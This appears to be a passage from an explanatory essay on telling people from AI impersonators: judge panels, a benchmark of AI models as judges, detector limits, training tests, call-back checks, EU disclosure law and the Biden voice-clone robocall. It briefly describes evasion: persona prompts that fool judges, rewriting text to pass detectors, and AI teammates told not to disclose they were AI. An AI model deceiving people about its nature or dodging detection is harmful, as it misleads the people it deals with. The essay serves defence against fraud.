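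In the test with pairs of faces by Gray and colleagues, untrained judges were right 42 per cent of the time. Suppose eleven such judges vote independently. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so we add up the chances of six, seven and so on up to eleven:

P(majority right) = Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.42^k × 0.58^(11−k) ≈ 0.29

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 11 judges are right. The table gives the same calculation for other panels. The bottom row uses the San Diego judges' 27 per cent accuracy against GPT-4.5 with the persona.

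| Each judge is right | Panel of 3 | Panel of 11 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 62% | 71% | 95% |
| 42% | 38% | 29% | 5% |
| 27% | 18% | 5% | Almost never |

Real judges' mistakes are rarely independent, though. If all eleven relied on the same mistaken cue and always agreed, the panel would be right 42 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. Shared errors therefore limit both the accuracy lost by using a panel when judges are worse than chance and the accuracy gained when they are better.

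Some fakes are also much easier to spot than others, so we can't predict how a panel will do from average accuracy alone. Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time on half the items and 14 per cent of the time on the other half. Their average is still 42 per cent. But a panel of eleven gets about 92 per cent of the easy items right and 0.2 per cent of the hard ones, or 46 per cent overall, which is slightly better than a single judge.

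The panel in this example would be close to useless for the fakes that matter most, because on the hard items its members would mostly agree with each other and be wrong. Someone who wants to check a suspicious call would do better to get a different kind of evidence than to play the recording to more colleagues.

### AI models as judges

GPT-5 was better than people at recognising its own short written answers. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models are also better than people at judging conversations, using 557 pairs of transcripts from the San Diego games. In each pair, the same kind of judge talked to a person in one transcript and to a machine in the other, and the model had to identify which witness was the person.

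The original human judges were right in 54.6 per cent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, was right 89.4 per cent of the time when given only the witnesses' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 77.9 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 75.9 per cent. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 clearly beat people, with up to 68 per cent. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini were about level with people. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right in fewer than half of the pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 40 per cent. The best models' lead is impressive because people had the advantage of asking the questions.

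Against the machines that had fooled people, though, the language models were much less accurate.

| Judge | Machine without persona | d' | Machine with persona | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 2.4 | 59.0% | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 2.1 | 57.6% | 0.3 |
| People | 68.5% | 0.7 | 39.9% | −0.4 |

The persona prompt lowered the language models' accuracy as judges by more than 35 points, a larger drop than it caused among people. The models still did slightly better than guessing, while people were wrong more often than right. An impersonator will use a persona, so the models' accuracy with the persona prompt is a better guide than their overall scores to how useful they would be as judges.

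GPTZero did about as well with the persona as without it. Hager and colleagues attribute this to its method, which measures how predictable each word is to a language model rather than what the witness is like. But it was right only 59 per cent of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time. The researchers conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. Statistical methods aren't reliable as a class. DetectGPT, an open-source program that also uses word probabilities, was right in 46 per cent of the pairs.

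GPTZero's 89 per cent also overstates how accurately it would classify a single message. In the benchmark, it could compare two conversations and pick the one that looked more human. When it labelled each witness separately, its accuracy was 77 per cent. Signal detection theory predicts roughly this result, since a d' of 1.77 gives at most 81 per cent in a two-party test with equal numbers of people and machines. If GPTZero's mistakes were evenly split, it would label about 23 per cent of people as machines.

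These results may not hold for newer impersonators. The best judges were released after the models they judged, and Hager and colleagues point out that the judges may have been trained on text from those models. An impersonator can also run a message through a detector before sending it and rewrite whatever the detector flags. At best, a detector of this kind can show that a language model wrote a message, but it can't confirm that the message came from a particular person, such as your sister.

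### Testing a training programme

Companies and police forces may want to train their staff instead. If staff catch more fakes after a course, that doesn't prove the course works, because they would also catch more if it merely made them suspicious of everything.

McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor (2025) taught one group of people about common flaws in synthetic faces, then tested them and an untrained group on photographs, GAN faces and diffusion faces. In the preliminary analysis reported in *AI Synthesised Faces*, accuracy was 62 per cent in the trained group and 55 per cent in the untrained group, a statistically significant difference. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average d' and c.

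| Group | Accuracy | d' | c | Synthetic faces caught | Photographs called synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55% | 0.26 | 0.01 | 55% | 44% |
| Trained | 62% | 0.34 | −0.56 | 77% | 65% |

The difference in d' could easily be chance, but the change in c is unlikely to be. It means trained people were much more willing to say "AI". They caught far more synthetic faces but also rejected about two in three real photographs.

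Accuracy could have risen with almost no improvement in people's ability to tell the faces apart, because saying "AI" more often raises the score when most of the faces are synthetic. The figures fit a test in which about two-thirds of the faces were synthetic, the proportion given by equal numbers of photographs, GAN faces and diffusion faces. With equal numbers of real and synthetic faces, the trained group would have scored about 56 per cent and the untrained group 55. If only one face in 20 had been synthetic, training would have lowered accuracy from about 56 per cent to 37.

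The course may still have produced a small real gain in d', since the margin of error for the gain runs from about −0.09 to 0.25. Other training has raised d', including the five-minute course by Gray and colleagues and the hint about virtual patients.

An employer who wants to test a course should randomly assign staff to take it or not, then compare the groups' d', c and false-alarm rates. It would also help to give a third group only a warning that fakes are common. If the course raises d' no more than the warning does, it has taught staff little more than suspicion. The test should use fakes from generators that weren't in the course, since fraudsters will use others too, and the employer should repeat it some weeks later.

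### Real people accused of being machines

A false alarm means that someone has judged a real person to be fake. These mistakes are common even without training. *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which participants saw only photographs of real people, and most confidently labelled many of the faces as fake.

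Someone accused of being a machine has the same problem as the woman in Turing's game, because an impostor can type anything they type. A language model can also produce the jokes, childhood memories and spelling mistakes they might offer as proof. Some people are probably more likely than others to be mistaken for machines. Cynthia Clay's judges doubted that she was human because she knew so much about Shakespeare, and people with foreign accents sounded less human-like to American listeners than their own voice clones did.

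Someone wrongly accused of being an AI may lose a job interview, a dating match or access to their bank account. Most of the harm comes from treating a suspicion as proof. Following it up with a quick check that an honest person can pass does far less damage. The check has to test something other than how human the person seems, or it will wrongly flag the same people again.

### Checks that don't depend on seeming human

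The simplest check is to end the conversation and call the person back on a number you already had. An impostor may have a perfect copy of your son's voice, but your call will go to your son's phone, so better voice clones don't weaken this check. In the Personal Imitation Game, interrogators had to decide from the chat alone. A phone call to the target would have given them better evidence than ten minutes of conversation.

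Calling the person to check works only if the phone number doesn't come from the suspicious message. Impostors often say that they have lost their phone and are using a new one, so that people won't call the real number. The check also fails if a thief has the phone or has persuaded the phone company to transfer the number. A person in real trouble may be unable to answer, so an unanswered call doesn't prove that the message was fake.

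Relatives or colleagues can also agree on a phrase in advance. Even a model trained on every public recording of someone can't work out a phrase they chose in private. The reference to New Orleans helped in a similar way, although the author's friend noticed it by luck. It is best to agree on the phrase in person, because an impostor with access to the family's messages could find it as easily as the AI found the author's old chats. People can still forget the phrase or give it to an impostor who asks for it first, and anyone who has heard it can use it again. The method also doesn't work with strangers, who have no agreed phrase.

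Signed provenance works for files rather than conversations. A camera, newspaper or government office uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to a picture or recording. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has been altered since. The signature proves where the file came from, but whether the content is true still depends on the signer's honesty and care. Most genuine recordings have no signature, and a screenshot or re-recording loses it, so a missing signature is only weak evidence that a file is fake.

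Image generators can mark their output with a pattern that computers can detect but people can't see. McGuire and colleagues doubt that this will help ordinary viewers much, because few have the means to read the marks and most won't look unless they are already suspicious. A mark can show that a picture is synthetic, but a picture without one may be genuine or may come from a generator that doesn't add marks.

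### What EU law now requires

Lawmakers can also require disclosure of AI use. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. People and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must themselves disclose this.

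The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed several deadlines but, as COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes, it kept the August date for Article 50. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that there was an exception for marking, which gave generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. That period has just ended. Nobody has to go back and mark or label material from before 2 August, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, aren't legally binding and were to apply only after formal adoption in all the EU's languages.

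Disclosure rules should help when the company behind a chatbot is honest, for example when a customer wonders whether the support agent is a person. They are much weaker against impostors, who are already breaking the law and won't mind breaking these rules too. Yan and colleagues needed only an instruction in the prompt to stop their AI teammates from disclosing that they were AI. People may also get used to seeing labels and take a missing one as a sign that they are talking to a human. Labels show only whether something is artificial, so they don't help people spot a human fraudster.

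### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire got a recorded phone call in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's upcoming primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician earned $150 for making the clone with ElevenLabs, which offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, was fined $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted them, was fined $1 million.

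A voter who has just heard this 40-second message needs to know whether the instruction comes from Biden. She can't ask any questions, because the message is a recording. Knowing whether a human or a machine is speaking wouldn't settle the matter, since real campaigns also use recorded calls and a human impressionist would have been just as much of a fraud.

The voice sounds like Biden's, which makes an unskilled impostor less likely, but by the rough figures above it favours the real Biden over a clone by only 1.2 to 1. The odds therefore depend almost entirely on how often a president would make such a call compared with how often someone would fake one. Biden would normally ask his supporters to vote, so a call asking them to stay at home is very strange, and that should count for far more than the sound of the voice.

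Several of the checks would have been little use to her. She had no agreed phrase with the president. Her phone didn't have the software to detect any mark hidden in the audio. American phone networks attach digital signatures to certify the caller's number, but Lingo had given these calls the highest rating, so the signature certified a fraudulent call. A disclosure law would have worked only if the people trying to deceive her had obeyed it.

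She could still call the state's election office on a number from its official website. Even without knowing whether the voice was real, she could see that she should vote, because losing her vote in the primary to a fake message would be a worse mistake than ignoring a politician's genuine request not to vote.
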